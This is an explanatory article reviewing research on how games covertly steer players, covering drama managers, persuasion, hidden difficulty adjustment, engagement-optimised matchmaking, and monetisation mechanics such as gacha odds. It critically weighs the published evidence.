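Here *τ* is a complete story, *p(τ)* is the share of plays the author wants it to have, and *q(τ)* is the share it actually gets. *D* is zero only when the two match for every story. With a target of 90% for the marsh, always urging gives a *D* of about 0.04 (using natural logarithms), while urging in three plays out of four gives about 0.12. Bhat and colleagues proved that choosing the best mix at each fork separately also gives the smallest possible *D* for the whole set of stories. In some cases the software can therefore calculate the mix during play, without first storing a huge tree of possible stories. In their tests the new method did only slightly better than the old one, but the proof guarantees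 that its *D* is as small as possible.

### What happens with real players

Roberts and colleagues tested their method on a version of *Anchorhead*, a text game in which the player explores a town to learn about a mansion they have inherited. The model had 29 plot points and 90 possible interventions. The target ruled out stories that scored below 0.55 on the author's scale and slightly favoured the best ones. Because the software could not compute a tree of all the stories, it worked from a sample and needed a fallback for players whose stories fell outside it. When the fallback was to do nothing, poor stories became more common than with no drama manager. When the software instead ran a new search from the player's current point in the story, stories scoring below 0.55 almost disappeared.

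All of those players were simulated, and the researchers had programmed them to behave as the model assumed. Real players may behave differently. Suppose the scout's advice brings 55% of people to the marsh, rather than the 80% that the designer expected. If she still speaks in three quarters of plays, 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 40%, or about 51%, will cross. The equation is still correct, but the result is 19 percentage points below the designer's target. A studio would have to measure the effect of each hint, ideally by choosing at random who receives it, before it could rely on the calculation.

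In *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues had people play a shortened *Anchorhead* twice, once with a drama manager and once without. The software used feedback from players to predict which events the current player would find interesting, then steered towards those events. The researchers report that it guided players through the game and gave them a better experience overall. However, people already know the game the second time, so the comparison depends heavily on which version they play first.

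Fitting the story to the player changes the purpose of the steering. In the marsh example, the author wants the same 70% whoever is playing, whereas software that knows something about the player can pick a different event for each person. Thue (2007) built PaSSAGE, a system that watches how someone plays, estimates how closely they match types such as fighters or storytellers, and chooses story events to suit them. In a study with 101 participants, some groups of players found the adapted stories more fun and felt they had more influence over them. Because the result holds only for those groups, it needs to be tested again on players of those types before anyone relies on it.

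*Personalized Interactive Narratives via Sequential Recommendation of Plot Points* (Yu and Riedl, 2014) combines this with steering in the stricter sense. Its drama manager learns a player's taste in stories, recommends a sequence of events within the story author's limits, and can also change the available paths so that the player is more likely to follow the recommendation. Software of this kind might present the marsh to an impatient player as a short cut and to a curious player as a place where people have disappeared, so that both would end up there.

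Story software can also use information about a player to make their choices harder. Barber and Kudenko's system, also covered in Roberts and Isbell's survey, generates soap-opera dilemmas, such as whether to betray a friend for personal gain. It estimates how the player would decide each dilemma and tends to select the one they would find hardest.

### Persuasion borrowed from psychology

Several research groups have based the scout's lines on social psychology, particularly the work of Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* describes a handful of principles that make people agree to requests. For instance, people tend to return favours, and they want things more when they are scarce.

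*Computational techniques for reasoning about and shaping player experiences in interactive narratives* (Roberts, 2010) turns such principles into a procedure. The software first selects a story event to aim for, then selects a form of influence that might bring it about, and finally fills in a sentence template to produce the words. Suppose the aim is to get the player into a crypt. Using scarcity, a gravedigger might say that the masons are sealing the crypt tonight. Using the principle of returning favours, he might give the player a lantern and then ask for help with a noise down there. Roberts describes players as "often unknowing" participants in creating the experience.

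In a pilot study using an online choose-your-own-adventure story, Roberts, Furst and colleagues found the first signs that social influence could guide players' decisions (*Using Influence and Persuasion to Shape Player Experiences*). Roberts and Isbell (2014) then tested two ways of generating influence during play, with varying success (*Lessons on Using Computationally Generated Influence for Shaping Narrative Experiences*). Players exposed to the influence went through stories closer to the author's goals, but did not differ significantly from other players in how much control they felt they had over the story.

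A small study can easily miss a modest loss of control, so a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule one out. A study needs roughly 250 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation in players' ratings. With 60 in each group, it would reliably detect only drops at least about twice that large.

There is less evidence for expert advice. Figueiredo and Paiva (2010), in *I want to slay that dragon*, attributed advice in a story to an expert, on the theory that people follow those who seem knowledgeable. They compared two groups of students, one with persuasive manipulations and one without, and asked the students to explain each choice. They report that they influenced players to follow a specific path. A later paper co-written by Paiva calls the findings promising but says that the study had too few participants for significant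 results. Expert advice is therefore a plausible way to steer players, but nobody has yet measured its effect properly in a story game. Figueiredo and Paiva (2011), in *I'm Sure I Made the Right Choice!*, designed software that selects among several such manipulations as a story unfolds, and tried it in a text-based story.

The later paper, *A Persuasive Storyteller Robot* by Paradeda, Ferreira and colleagues, used gaze instead of words to steer the listener's choices. Emys, a robot that is only a head, told a medieval story in which the listener governs a country under threat. At each of 16 to 19 decisions, two buttons appeared on a touch screen. The robot looked at the listener, then at the buttons, and kept its gaze on the one it was supposed to promote. Sometimes it glanced back at the listener for emphasis.

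Only four people took part, far too few to measure an effect. Most of them did not realise that the robot was trying to persuade them, at least partly because they weren't looking at it. The researchers noticed that people read the buttons first and looked up at the robot afterwards, by which time it had often finished its gesture. The participants' failure to notice is therefore weak evidence that the persuasion was subtle. Paradeda and colleagues planned to make the movement longer and more frequent, and Paradeda, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) then studied the assertiveness of a persuasive robot character in *The Role of Assertiveness in a Storytelling Game*.

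### Two prisoners and a choice of endings

*Influencing User Choices in Interactive Narratives Using Indexter's Pairwise Event Salience Hypothesis* (Farrell and Ware, 2017) reports the most informative of these experiments. It steered readers without a persuasive character, by arranging which of their earlier decisions an ending would bring to mind. The method draws on memory research, which suggests that people file the events of a story by who acts, when, where, how and why, so an event in a gym makes it easier to recall an earlier event in the same gym. The researchers expected readers to prefer the ending that reminded them of more of their earlier choices.

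The story is about two prisoners, Ernest and Roy, whom the prison bully has threatened. Ernest wants to escape along the highway, while Roy wants to kill the bully in the gym. They help each other until the last moment, when only one can carry out his plan and the reader decides which.

The software randomly assigned each reader one of the two endings as a target. Before the final decision, the reader made four smaller choices, each between an option that shared something with the target and one that fitted neither ending. For example, when a guard caught one of the prisoners stealing, every reader could have him clean a bathroom. The alternative was picking up litter along the highway if the target was escape, or wiping down equipment in the gym if it was revenge.

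Farrell and Ware recruited 260 people online and analysed data from the 124 who answered every plot question correctly and chose at least one option that matched their target.

| Target ending | Readers | Chose escape | Chose revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 62 | 46 (74%) | 16 (26%) |
| Revenge | 62 | 32 (52%) | 30 (48%) |

The share choosing revenge was 22 or 23 percentage points higher among readers whom the researchers steered towards it. If the steering had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments. In all, 76 of the 124 readers (61%) chose the ending the researchers had picked for them.

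Every reader had a target, so the experiment has no unsteered group. Farrell and Ware say that readers generally prefer escape by about three to one. If that holds without steering, the 74% in the escape group is the normal figure, and the whole effect comes from the readers steered towards revenge.

How the researchers chose whom to analyse is a bigger worry. They left out anyone who never picked an option that matched the target. In the revenge group, this removed readers who passed up every chance to side with Roy, such as by having the prisoners get their knives ready. These may well have been the people who disliked violence most, and dropping them would raise the share of revenge endings even if the earlier choices had no influence on the last one. Comparing everyone in each group who finished the story would remove this problem, but would probably also make the effect look smaller.

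The experiment also had predecessors that failed. Farrell, Ware and Baker (2019), in *Manipulating Narrative Salience in Interactive Stories Using Indexter’s Pairwise Event Salience Hypothesis*, describe three earlier versions:

- In the first, with 68 readers, the story simply contained events that matched the target ending, and the reader chose only the ending.
- The second, with 88 readers, added choices that had nothing to do with the endings, such as whether Roy hides his knife in his sleeve or his trouser leg.
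- The third, with 74 readers, offered choices in which both options matched the target, such as picking up litter along the highway or mowing the grass there.

None of the three had a detectable effect. Testing four versions increases the chance that one appears to work by luck, but the fourth version's result remains statistically significant after the usual correction (multiplying its p-value of about 0.0076 by four gives 0.03, below the customary limit of 0.05).

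Reminding readers of events had no effect unless they had chosen those events themselves, from options that really differed. Farrell and colleagues point to other research in which players felt more in control when their options differed in things like place or person. They conclude that people given meaningful choices tend to pick endings that remind them of those choices. One matching choice seems to be enough, since readers who had made two or three were not significantly more likely to choose the target than those who had made one.

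Farrell and Ware suggest that readers may act as co-authors who want a coherent plot, but perhaps only at the end of a story, when people like to see loose ends resolved. Early on, they might prefer new places and characters. If so, a designer could use the method to influence which ending players choose, but not which path they take from the first village.

### Guidance that players don't notice

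When Farrell and Ware asked their readers afterwards whether the author had tried to influence them towards one of the endings, 82% said they had not felt any influence. The researchers see this as a success because it means a designer can influence readers covertly without spoiling their sense of making their own decisions.

That percentage is hard to interpret without a comparison. Some readers of a story with no steering would also say that the author was pushing them, if only because the question suggests it. If 18% of those readers said so, readers of the steered story had not noticed the real steering. If only 3% did, a fair number had noticed something. Asking an unsteered group the same question would provide the comparison and also show how many readers choose escape when nobody interferes.

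Players' sense of freedom is an even poorer guide to how much a game has steered them. In the marsh example, the scout changes the path of 30 players in every 100, but all 100 chose a direction at the fork, and nearly all could honestly say the decision was theirs. Roberts and Isbell's 2014 results are consistent with this, since the stories moved towards the author's goals while players' sense of control did not measurably change. In the prison story, the steering seems to have required choices that felt meaningful to players. A designer who gives players more such choices may find them easier to guide.

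All of this evidence comes from short stories, mostly in text. Farrell and Ware's readers earned ten cents for finishing and another ninety for answering the questions correctly, and they had known Roy and Ernest for only a few minutes. Someone who has spent thirty hours with a companion character might follow her advice more readily, or might know her well enough to notice when she is pushing. The samples are also too small to detect the modest effects that matter to a large studio. An experiment needs almost 400 players in each group, about six times as many as Farrell and Ware had, to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of players who choose a path.

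A second play can also reveal things that the first one hides. Bhat and colleagues warn that someone who repeats the same actions may notice the game responding in the same way. If noises come from the same building every time the player walks past, the player will soon notice the trick. A drama manager that picks its interventions at random is harder to detect. The scout speaks up in 75% of plays, so a player who reaches the fork twice will hear her urge the marsh both times in 56% of cases, once in 38% and never in 6%. To work out the rule behind her advice, players would have to pool records from many plays.

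## How games adjust difficulty and opponents to keep people playing

Games can influence how often players win through dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA), which changes the difficulty during play in response to the player's behaviour. For example, an enemy may start to miss more often, a crate may hold an extra bandage, or a puzzle may supply easier pieces. Early systems were designed to give players a good challenge. Some later ones are designed to keep people playing for longer, and studios have tested these on hundreds of thousands of players.

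### Keeping a fight exciting

Robin Hunicke made the case for DDA in 2005, building on Hamlet, a system that she and Vernell Chapman had added to the shooter *Half-Life*. Hunicke and Chapman, in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, wanted to help players who were "flailing", meaning that they kept running out of what they needed to get past an obstacle. Hamlet records how much damage a player takes from moment to moment, and estimates the chance that the damage still to come will exceed the player's remaining health:

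```
P(health runs out) = 1 − F( (h − μt) / (σ√t) )
```

- *h* is the player's health now.
- *μ* is the average damage per second, and *σ* is its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies.
- *t* is the number of seconds to look ahead.
- *F* gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity (one that follows the bell curve) falls below the value in brackets.

Suppose a player has 45 health points and has been losing an average of 3 points a second, with a standard deviation of 5. Over the next ten seconds she should lose about 30 points, give or take 16, so she has a 17% chance of dying. If the game leaves a health pack worth 15 points in her path, the chance falls to about 3%. The estimate is crude because it assumes that the damage in each second is independent of the damage in the next. In practice, enemies who have cornered a player tend to keep hitting her.

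In Hunicke and Chapman's design, Hamlet can weaken an enemy who is already attacking. This works at once, but players may notice that the enemy's aim has suddenly got worse. Hamlet can also change enemies who have yet to appear. Players are less likely to notice this, but its effect is harder to predict. The same controls can serve different aims. One policy keeps players at around half health and tolerates mistakes, while another, for experienced players, has them fighting back from 15 or 20% health most of the time.

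The researchers planned to attach heart-rate monitors to players and count Hamlet a success if it kept them alive longer in the game without making them less excited. Their idea of a good challenge came from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who used "flow" to mean complete absorption in a task that is neither too hard nor too easy. Much of the later research on DDA uses the same theory. *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design* (Guo, Thawonmas and Ren, 2024) calls this reliance "unhealthy" and proposes starting from a designer's goals instead.

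Valve's *Left 4 Dead* (2008), in which four players fight through crowds of infected people, paces its attacks with a system called the director. The director keeps a stress estimate for each player, which rises when the player takes damage or an enemy dies nearby, and falls when nothing is happening. While the estimate is low, the director keeps sending enemies. Once the estimate passes a set level, the director keeps up the attack for a few seconds, then stops adding enemies and gives the players about half a minute of quiet before starting again.

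The director mostly changes when attacks come, while the difficulty setting the players chose determines how strong each enemy is. It can't distinguish a terrified player from one who is badly hurt and enjoying it. But it is designed to alternate tension and rest within a session, and a player who happily stops after an hour has had the experience the designers wanted.

### Making people play more rounds

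Electronic Arts (EA), one of the largest game publishers, had a different objective. In an EA patent application, *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters*, Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues (2018) write that developers want "to engage users for as long as possible". They reason that people who play a game for longer are more likely to be enjoying it, but the software they describe predicts only how long someone will play.

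Five of the inventors had already published the mathematics in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017). They objected that earlier systems waited for signs of boredom or frustration before reacting, and couldn't calculate how strongly to react. They represented a game as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. A point might be the third attempt at level 12. From there the player can win and move on to level 13, lose and try again, or leave. Each arrow has a probability, and making the level easier raises the probability of a win. The software chooses the difficulties that keep players in the game for as long as possible.

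A single round is enough to show how this works. Let *w* be the chance that the player wins:

```
E = 1 + w(1 − c₁)R₁ + (1 − w)(1 − c₂)R₂
```

- *E* is the expected number of rounds, including this one.
- *c₁* and *c₂* are the shares of players who leave after a win and after a loss.
- *R₁* and *R₂* are the further rounds expected from players who stay after a win and after a loss.

Suppose 5% of players leave after a win and 20% after a loss. Those who stay after a win play another 10 rounds on average, and those who stay after a loss play another 8. The formula then becomes:

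```
E = 1 + 9.5w + 6.4(1 − w)
```

If players win 40% of the time, they play 8.64 rounds on average. If the studio secretly makes the game easier so that they win 70% of the time, they play 9.57 rounds, about 11% more. The studio can work this out using only its records of how often players leave after each result, without knowing why they leave.

EA used the method in several commercial games and measured its effect on real players. Xue and colleagues report that it improved engagement by up to 9%, with a neutral effect on revenue. The 9% was the best result, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

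### Why the easiest game is not always best

With these numbers, players who always won would play the most, an average of 10.5 rounds. But the formula assumes that the other numbers stay the same as the game gets easier, and they probably won't. Players who never lose may get bored and leave more often after a win, or they may run out of content.

Suppose a player has ten levels left, nobody leaves after a win, and everyone leaves after the last level. The table shows the expected number of rounds when 10% or 20% of players leave after each loss:

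| Chance of winning each round | Rounds if 10% leave after a loss | Rounds if 20% leave after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 12.3 | 8.4 |
| 35% | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 5.6 |

A studio that wanted people to play as many rounds as possible would have to find out how patient each player is. It would set the difficulty so that patient players lose almost two rounds in three, because each loss takes up time without using up levels, and it would let less patient players win every time. A studio that wanted people to finish the game would choose the easiest setting for both groups.

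In *A Difficulty-Aware Framework for Churn Prediction and Intervention in Games*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a system for a commercial puzzle game that estimates how hard a level is for each player. It learns how much effort each player usually spends on levels of a given difficulty, then subtracts that from the effort the player has just spent. For example, if one player usually needs six attempts at a level of that difficulty, another usually needs sixteen, and both have just needed twelve, their scores are +6 and −4. The system therefore treats the level as hard for the first player and easy for the second.

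Players in this game were generally more likely to leave when their score was far above or below zero. This effect changed over time, so the software estimates it separately for different stages of play and selects the adjustment with the lowest predicted risk that the player will leave. That prediction covers only the current moment, whereas EA's method accounts for the whole game. In an A/B test, the adjustments significantly increased both retention and engagement.

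Data from one of EA's competitive games also suggest that constant winning isn't ideal. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, grouped players by their last three results and counted how many then stopped playing for a week:

| Last three results, oldest first | Players who stopped |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

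Players who had just won after two losses were the least likely to stop. But the data come from ordinary play, not a randomised test. People who win three matches in a row may be more skilled, or have played for longer that evening, and might have stopped more often whatever their results.

### Secretly easier boards

The best published randomised experiment on difficulty took place in a free-to-play mobile game resembling *Candy Crush Saga*. Players match coloured pieces on a board to complete levels, each with a limited number of moves or a limited time. The game company ran the experiment to find out whether easier boards would stop players from leaving, and Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) analysed the results in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*.

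The game made players wait in two ways. They had up to five lives and lost one each time they failed a level, and the game gave back one life every half hour. From level 40 onwards, players also reached a gate every 20 levels and had to wait five days before going on. They could skip either wait with coins, which they could buy with real money, and passing a gate cost about a dollar's worth of coins. Coins also bought extras that made a level easier.

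The company therefore expected players to spend less on extras in an easier game. Its records seemed to confirm this, since players were more likely to spend money on the harder levels, though they were also more likely to quit the game there.

About 330,000 players took part, all of whom had passed level 20 and then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. The company randomly gave about 42% of them easier boards, while the rest, a control group, got normal boards. Both groups had the same levels and goals, but on the easier boards, pieces of the same colour were more likely to appear next to each other and special pieces were more common.

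The less someone had played in the previous week, the larger the change. Players who had played almost 20 rounds got a 20% higher chance of adjacent matching colours, while those who had played five or fewer got an increase of up to 100%. The software recalculated this every midnight, so if easier boards led someone to play more, their boards became harder again.

This makes later days difficult to interpret, because players' own behaviour affects which boards they get. Ascarza and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the first day, when only the random assignment separated the groups:

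| Result | Normal boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won on the first day | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played on the first day | 5.57 | 6.81 |
| New levels passed on the first day | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Players who returned within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Players who returned within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

Players with easier boards played more rounds partly because winning doesn't use up a life, so their lives lasted longer. But they were also more willing to go on. When they had lives left after a round, they started another within ten minutes 83.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% in the control group. The differences in return rates are only two or three percentage points, but with this many players, they are very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

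Players with easier boards used an extra in 2.04% of rounds, compared with 2.29% for the other group, and were slightly less likely to use coins in a given round. The share of rounds in which someone spent real money was about 0.13% in both groups. Easier boards thus replaced some of the help that players would have bought with coins, many of which the game had given them at the start, but did not measurably reduce real-money purchases per round.

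Over the whole first day, players with easier boards spent more, partly because they played more rounds. They had 0.69 rounds with a real purchase for every 100 players, about a fifth more than the control group's 0.57.

Easier boards reduced players' need to pay for help, but made them more willing to pay at the gates. Among players waiting at a gate, the share of rounds with a real payment to pass it rose from 0.105% to 0.124%. That result is weaker than the others, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 40 experiments. The corresponding increase for coins, from 0.55% to 0.63%, is much less likely to be due to chance. Ascarza and colleagues think that progress makes people want more progress. A player who has passed several levels in an evening is keen to see the next one, and so more willing to pay a dollar at the gate than wait five days.

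After 30 days, players in the easier group had been active on about one more day and had completed about ten more rounds than those in the control group. They had reached level 44 on average, compared with level 42. They had also spent more, and the difference in spending grew over the month. Using an assumed price for advertisements and an average purchase of $4.21, Ascarza and colleagues estimate that the easier boards earned the company an extra $0.07 or $0.08 per player (they give both figures). About four-fifths of this came from purchases. For every million players, it would come to at least $70,000, from a change that costs almost nothing to make.

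The gains from easier boards varied among players. Players who had bought something before level 20 brought in more than twice the average extra revenue, although they didn't increase their playing any more than others did. Players who had been stuck on a level for a long time played much more when given easier boards, but their spending didn't rise more than average, except at gates. A studio would therefore give the easiest boards to stuck players if it wanted to relieve frustration, but to past spenders if it wanted revenue.

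The experiment included only people who were already playing little, so it doesn't rule out that easier boards would bore regular players or reduce sales to them. The company also did not compare different amounts of help by random assignment, so the best amount is unknown. Ascarza and colleagues suggest studying what happens when normal boards return, since players who have won with hidden help may have learned less. The data cover wins, returns and payments, but not whether people enjoyed the extra ten rounds.

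### Choosing human opponents

In a game between people, the software can choose each player's opponents, though it can't quietly weaken them. Most online games use matchmaking, which sorts waiting players into matches and usually aims for fairness. Games such as *Halo* estimate each player's skill from past results and put players of similar skill together. *TrueSkill 2* (2018), a Microsoft report on one such rating system, describes the goal as "fair and enjoyable matches".

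Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues proposed matching players for engagement instead of fairness. Their method, engagement-optimised matchmaking, predicts how likely each player is to stop playing after a win, a loss or a draw. For every possible pair, it works out the likely results and adds up the two players' risks of leaving. It then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total risk.

In a hypothetical example, four players are waiting for a match. Ana and Ben are strong, Cal and Dee are weak, and a strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time. Ana has been losing, so she has a 30% chance of leaving after another loss and a 5% chance after a win. The others each have a 6% chance of leaving after a loss and a 4% chance after a win.

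| Pairing | Ana's chance of winning | Cal's chance of winning | Expected departures per 100 such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben and Cal–Dee | 50% | 50% | 32.5 |
| Ana–Cal and Ben–Dee | 80% | 20% | 25.6 |

The first pairing is fair, but the software would choose the second because it keeps about seven more players for every 100 groups of four. Cal and Dee would then face opponents who would probably beat them, mainly so that Ana gets a win. If Cal loses often enough, his own risk of leaving will rise and the software will find someone for him to beat.

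Fair matching is sometimes the best way to keep people playing. Suppose that only the result of the next match affects whether people leave. If two players are less likely to leave after a draw than after a match with a winner and a loser, the software should try to produce draws, most obviously by matching equal opponents. If they are more likely to leave after a draw, equal matching is the worst possible policy. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues treat the effect of draws as something to measure in each game.

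The researchers tested their method in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches from an EA game. With 500 players waiting, it kept an average of 261.2 in the game after one match, compared with 259.2 for matching by skill and 259.7 for random pairing. With only 100 players, it did slightly worse than matching by skill. The researchers calculate that a 0.7% advantage per match would grow to 15% over 20 matches, but this assumes the advantage repeats in full each time. The simulation also used the same predictions to choose the pairs and to decide who left, so its players, like the simulated players of *Anchorhead*, behaved exactly as the software predicted.

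In *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) later worked out the best strategy over a whole series of matches. They began with a simplified game that has two skill levels and in which people leave only after a losing streak. They proved that the best policy in this game matches as many strong players who are one loss away from leaving as it can with weak players who are not. Ana and Cal's match is an example of this pairing. When there are many weak players, the best policy sometimes also gives strong players opponents who are themselves about to leave, accepting that some of those opponents will do so.

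The study appeared in *Management Science* in 2026. In a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, titled *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), Lei says "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing". Using data from 5.4 million matches on the chess site Lichess, the researchers calculated that their policy would increase engagement by 4 to 6% compared with matching by skill. Lichess did not pair anyone this way, so the figure depends on how well the model describes real chess players.

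For years, some players of the shooter series *Call of Duty* had complained that it matched people too strictly by skill, so that every evening felt like a tournament. *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024), from the series' publisher, Activision, describes an experiment early that year in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. Activision allowed wider skill gaps within matches for half of the game's North American players, and compared them with the other half after a month. According to PC Gamer, the company ran the test secretly.

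Significantly fewer players returned within 14 days at every skill level except the top tenth, where more returned. About 80% of players became more likely to quit mid-match, and lopsided results became more common for everyone. The company also got bad results when it tried protecting only the weakest quarter of players and loosening the rules for the rest. When it tried stricter matching than usual, the best players suffered, and it dropped the idea.

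Activision says the loss of returning players may look small but would compound, because as the weakest players leave, those just above them become the weakest and leave in turn. That is plausible, but a month-long test can't confirm it. Friends also play together, which partly mixed the two groups and makes the comparison less reliable. The company was also defending an unpopular practice with experiments it had chosen to publish.

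This result is compatible with the case for engagement-optimised matchmaking. Activision loosened the rules for half its players without regard to who had been losing, which exposed many weak players to more defeats. The optimised methods make a match unfair only when that is predicted to stop someone from leaving. This could help even if matching were otherwise perfectly fair, since about 3% of players will lose five even matches in a row by chance. An optimiser could give a player an easier match after the third or fourth loss.

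Activision's matchmaking uses several factors, including skill, which comes after connection quality and waiting time. The company's published list of factors does not include a player's risk of leaving. Engagement still influences the system, because Activision judges its settings partly by how many people come back. The company says it cannot measure fun directly, so it uses return rates, quitting, surveys and match results instead. Activision can therefore tune its matchmaking for retention without the software predicting what any individual player will do.

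### Adjustment that players can't detect

In its patent documents, EA is unusually frank about hiding difficulty adjustments from players. In the 2018 application, Aghdaie and colleagues criticise racing games that speed up the player's car when it falls behind, because players notice the car behaving inconsistently. They recommend changing things that players can't see. For example, the software can lower an enemy's health if it is invisible, but should change something else if the game displays that health as a number. They also mention changing a character's throwing accuracy, the height of a jump and how quickly the controls respond.

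The patent that followed, *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2022), describes processes that "may not be detectable" by users. One of its claims covers choosing each level's difficulty based on the win rate that would keep a particular player sufficiently engaged. Another EA patent, summarised in Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323*, says that the adjustment is "undetectable by a user" in some versions. EA also holds a patent on matchmaking, which Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,327* links to longer playing time.

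Companies patent many things they never build, so a patent doesn't show that its owner uses the invention. The evidence that EA has adjusted difficulty to raise engagement comes from Xue and colleagues, who say they did it in several of the company's games. There is no comparable evidence for engagement-optimised matchmaking, because its inventors describe only a simulation of it.

In 2020, three players sued EA in California, alleging that it used dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) in its football, American football and ice hockey games to make matches harder and so sell more loot boxes, which are packs of random virtual goods. EA denied this, and the players withdrew the case the following year, so no court ruled on it. EA said it had let the players speak to its engineers, who confirmed that the modes in question didn't adjust difficulty. The 2017 paper doesn't name the games that used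 the method, so it doesn't contradict EA's denial.

Designers usually hide dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) because they believe players dislike seeing it. If a jump that failed a minute ago suddenly succeeds, the player may stop trusting the game or feel that the success wasn't earned. There is little evidence that players dislike visible adjustment, but hidden adjustment can improve the experience. When researchers secretly adjusted a game's timer to suit each volunteer's performance, those volunteers found the game more immersive than a comparison group did.

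Just believing that a game adapts can have a similar effect. In a British experiment, about 20 people played the survival game *Don't Starve* twice. The researchers told them that an AI would adapt the second round to their skill, but the game was the same both times. The players rated the second round as more immersive. Some found it easier and others harder, and they gave reasons, such as useful items turning up when they needed them.

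People might have enjoyed the second round more because they had learned how to play. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with about 40 new people in two groups, told only one group about the AI, and found the same effect. These small studies measured people's impressions shortly after playing, so they don't show whether such a belief would bring anyone back the next day.

The usual argument for secrecy is weaker if hearing about an adaptive AI makes a game more absorbing, because a studio may then lose less than it fears by announcing the adjustment, or may even gain from it. The studio could test this by randomly assigning players to four groups, with normal or adjusted difficulty, and with or without a notice that the game adapts. The notice would be false for players with normal difficulty, so the studio should correct it afterwards.

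As with the readers of the prison story, players' impressions are a poor guide to what the software is doing. Players may be convinced that a football game fixed a match, but that is weak evidence that it did. A lack of complaints is equally weak evidence that a game isn't steering its players.

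## How rewards, waiting times and characters bring players back and sell to them

Changing the difficulty only affects people who have already opened the game. To bring them back the next day, designers often build an engagement loop, in which a prompt leads to an action, the action earns a reward, and the game supplies a reason to return. In a game about a pet fox, for example, the player might get a phone message in the morning that the fox is hungry. The player opens the game and feeds the fox, which earns a treasure chest that takes eight hours to open. In the evening, a second message says the chest is ready, and by then the fox is hungry again.

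Some games give random rewards, such as a chest that might hold ten coins or a rare hat. B. F. Skinner and other psychologists found that animals keep pressing a lever for longer after the food stops if it used to come unpredictably. After a few presses without food, a rat that used to get it every time has evidence that something has changed, but a rat used to long gaps does not. Unlike these animals, players can read the odds and tell each other what they got, so a designer can't use these experiments to predict how much longer a random chest will keep people playing.

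A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as running out of moves with one piece left to clear. Many puzzle games offer extra moves for sale at that moment. The offer may be worth taking, because the player is close to finishing. On a slot machine, a near miss such as two cherries and a lemon doesn't help predict the next spin. Gambling researchers disagree about how much near misses prolong play on slot machines.

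The longer a player keeps up a daily streak, the more they lose by missing a day. Suppose a game gives 10 coins on the first day, 20 on the second, and so on up to 70 on the seventh. It then gives 70 every day, but starts again at 10 after a missed day. Counting the smaller rewards while the streak recovers, a player loses 130 coins by missing day two and 280 by missing day eight.

Energy, which players spend on actions and which refills over time, rewards frequent visits. In the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, an empty stock of lives refilled completely in two and a half hours, so players who stayed away longer gained no extra lives. Energy can also get scarcer as the game goes on. *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (Zagal, Björk and Lewis, 2013) reports that in *SimCity Social* the player's city grew faster than the energy needed to run it, so players had to wait longer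 and longer or pay.

Limited events and offers add a deadline. *SimCity Social* advertised discounted buildings as a "One Time Offer!" that the player would never see again. In *FarmVille*, crops took a set time to ripen, and most withered within about a day if nobody harvested them. Zagal and colleagues object to the withering because it makes people arrange their day around the game, but they don't object to the ripening, which gives players something to look forward to.

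### Loot boxes and character lotteries

Players who buy a loot box pay before they know what is in it. Many mobile games sell characters this way, in lotteries called "gacha" after Japanese toy vending machines.

Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of producing the character a player wants. Many people would expect 100 draws to be enough. But each draw fails 99% of the time, whatever happened before, so the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

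```
0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37
```

| Draws | Players who still don't have the character |
|---|---|
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 300 | 5% |

At $2 a draw, one player in twenty would spend about $600 and get nothing they wanted.

Some games therefore guarantee the prize after a certain number of failures. If the hundredth draw always succeeds, nobody pays more than $200, and players who keep going until they win need about 63 draws on average instead of 100. The guarantee also gives players a reason to continue. After 80 failures, a player still needs 100 more draws on average without the guarantee, but only about 18 with it. Stopping then would waste that progress, especially if the game resets the count when the character goes off sale.

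*Genshin Impact* (2020) guarantees a character of the highest rank by the ninetieth draw, though not necessarily the advertised one. Players can also try the advertised character for free, so they can grow to like the character before they start paying.

### Characters who make the offer

Players in *Dragon Age: Origins* return to a camp between adventures to rest and talk to their companions. A merchant called Levi Dryden, who needs help reclaiming a fortress, may appear there. A writer for This Is My Joystick, who wanted to collect every quest, found that the option to accept this one read "Give me a moment (Download Content)". The quest was an add-on called *Warden's Keep*, which cost $7 on the day the game came out.

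Levi's pitch relies on players' habit of accepting quests from strangers in the game, who rarely ask for real money. But players could see from the label that a download was involved before they agreed to anything. In a review of the add-on, *Warden's Keep is way too short to recommend*, the player dudacles called the introduction clever but "a bit dirty".

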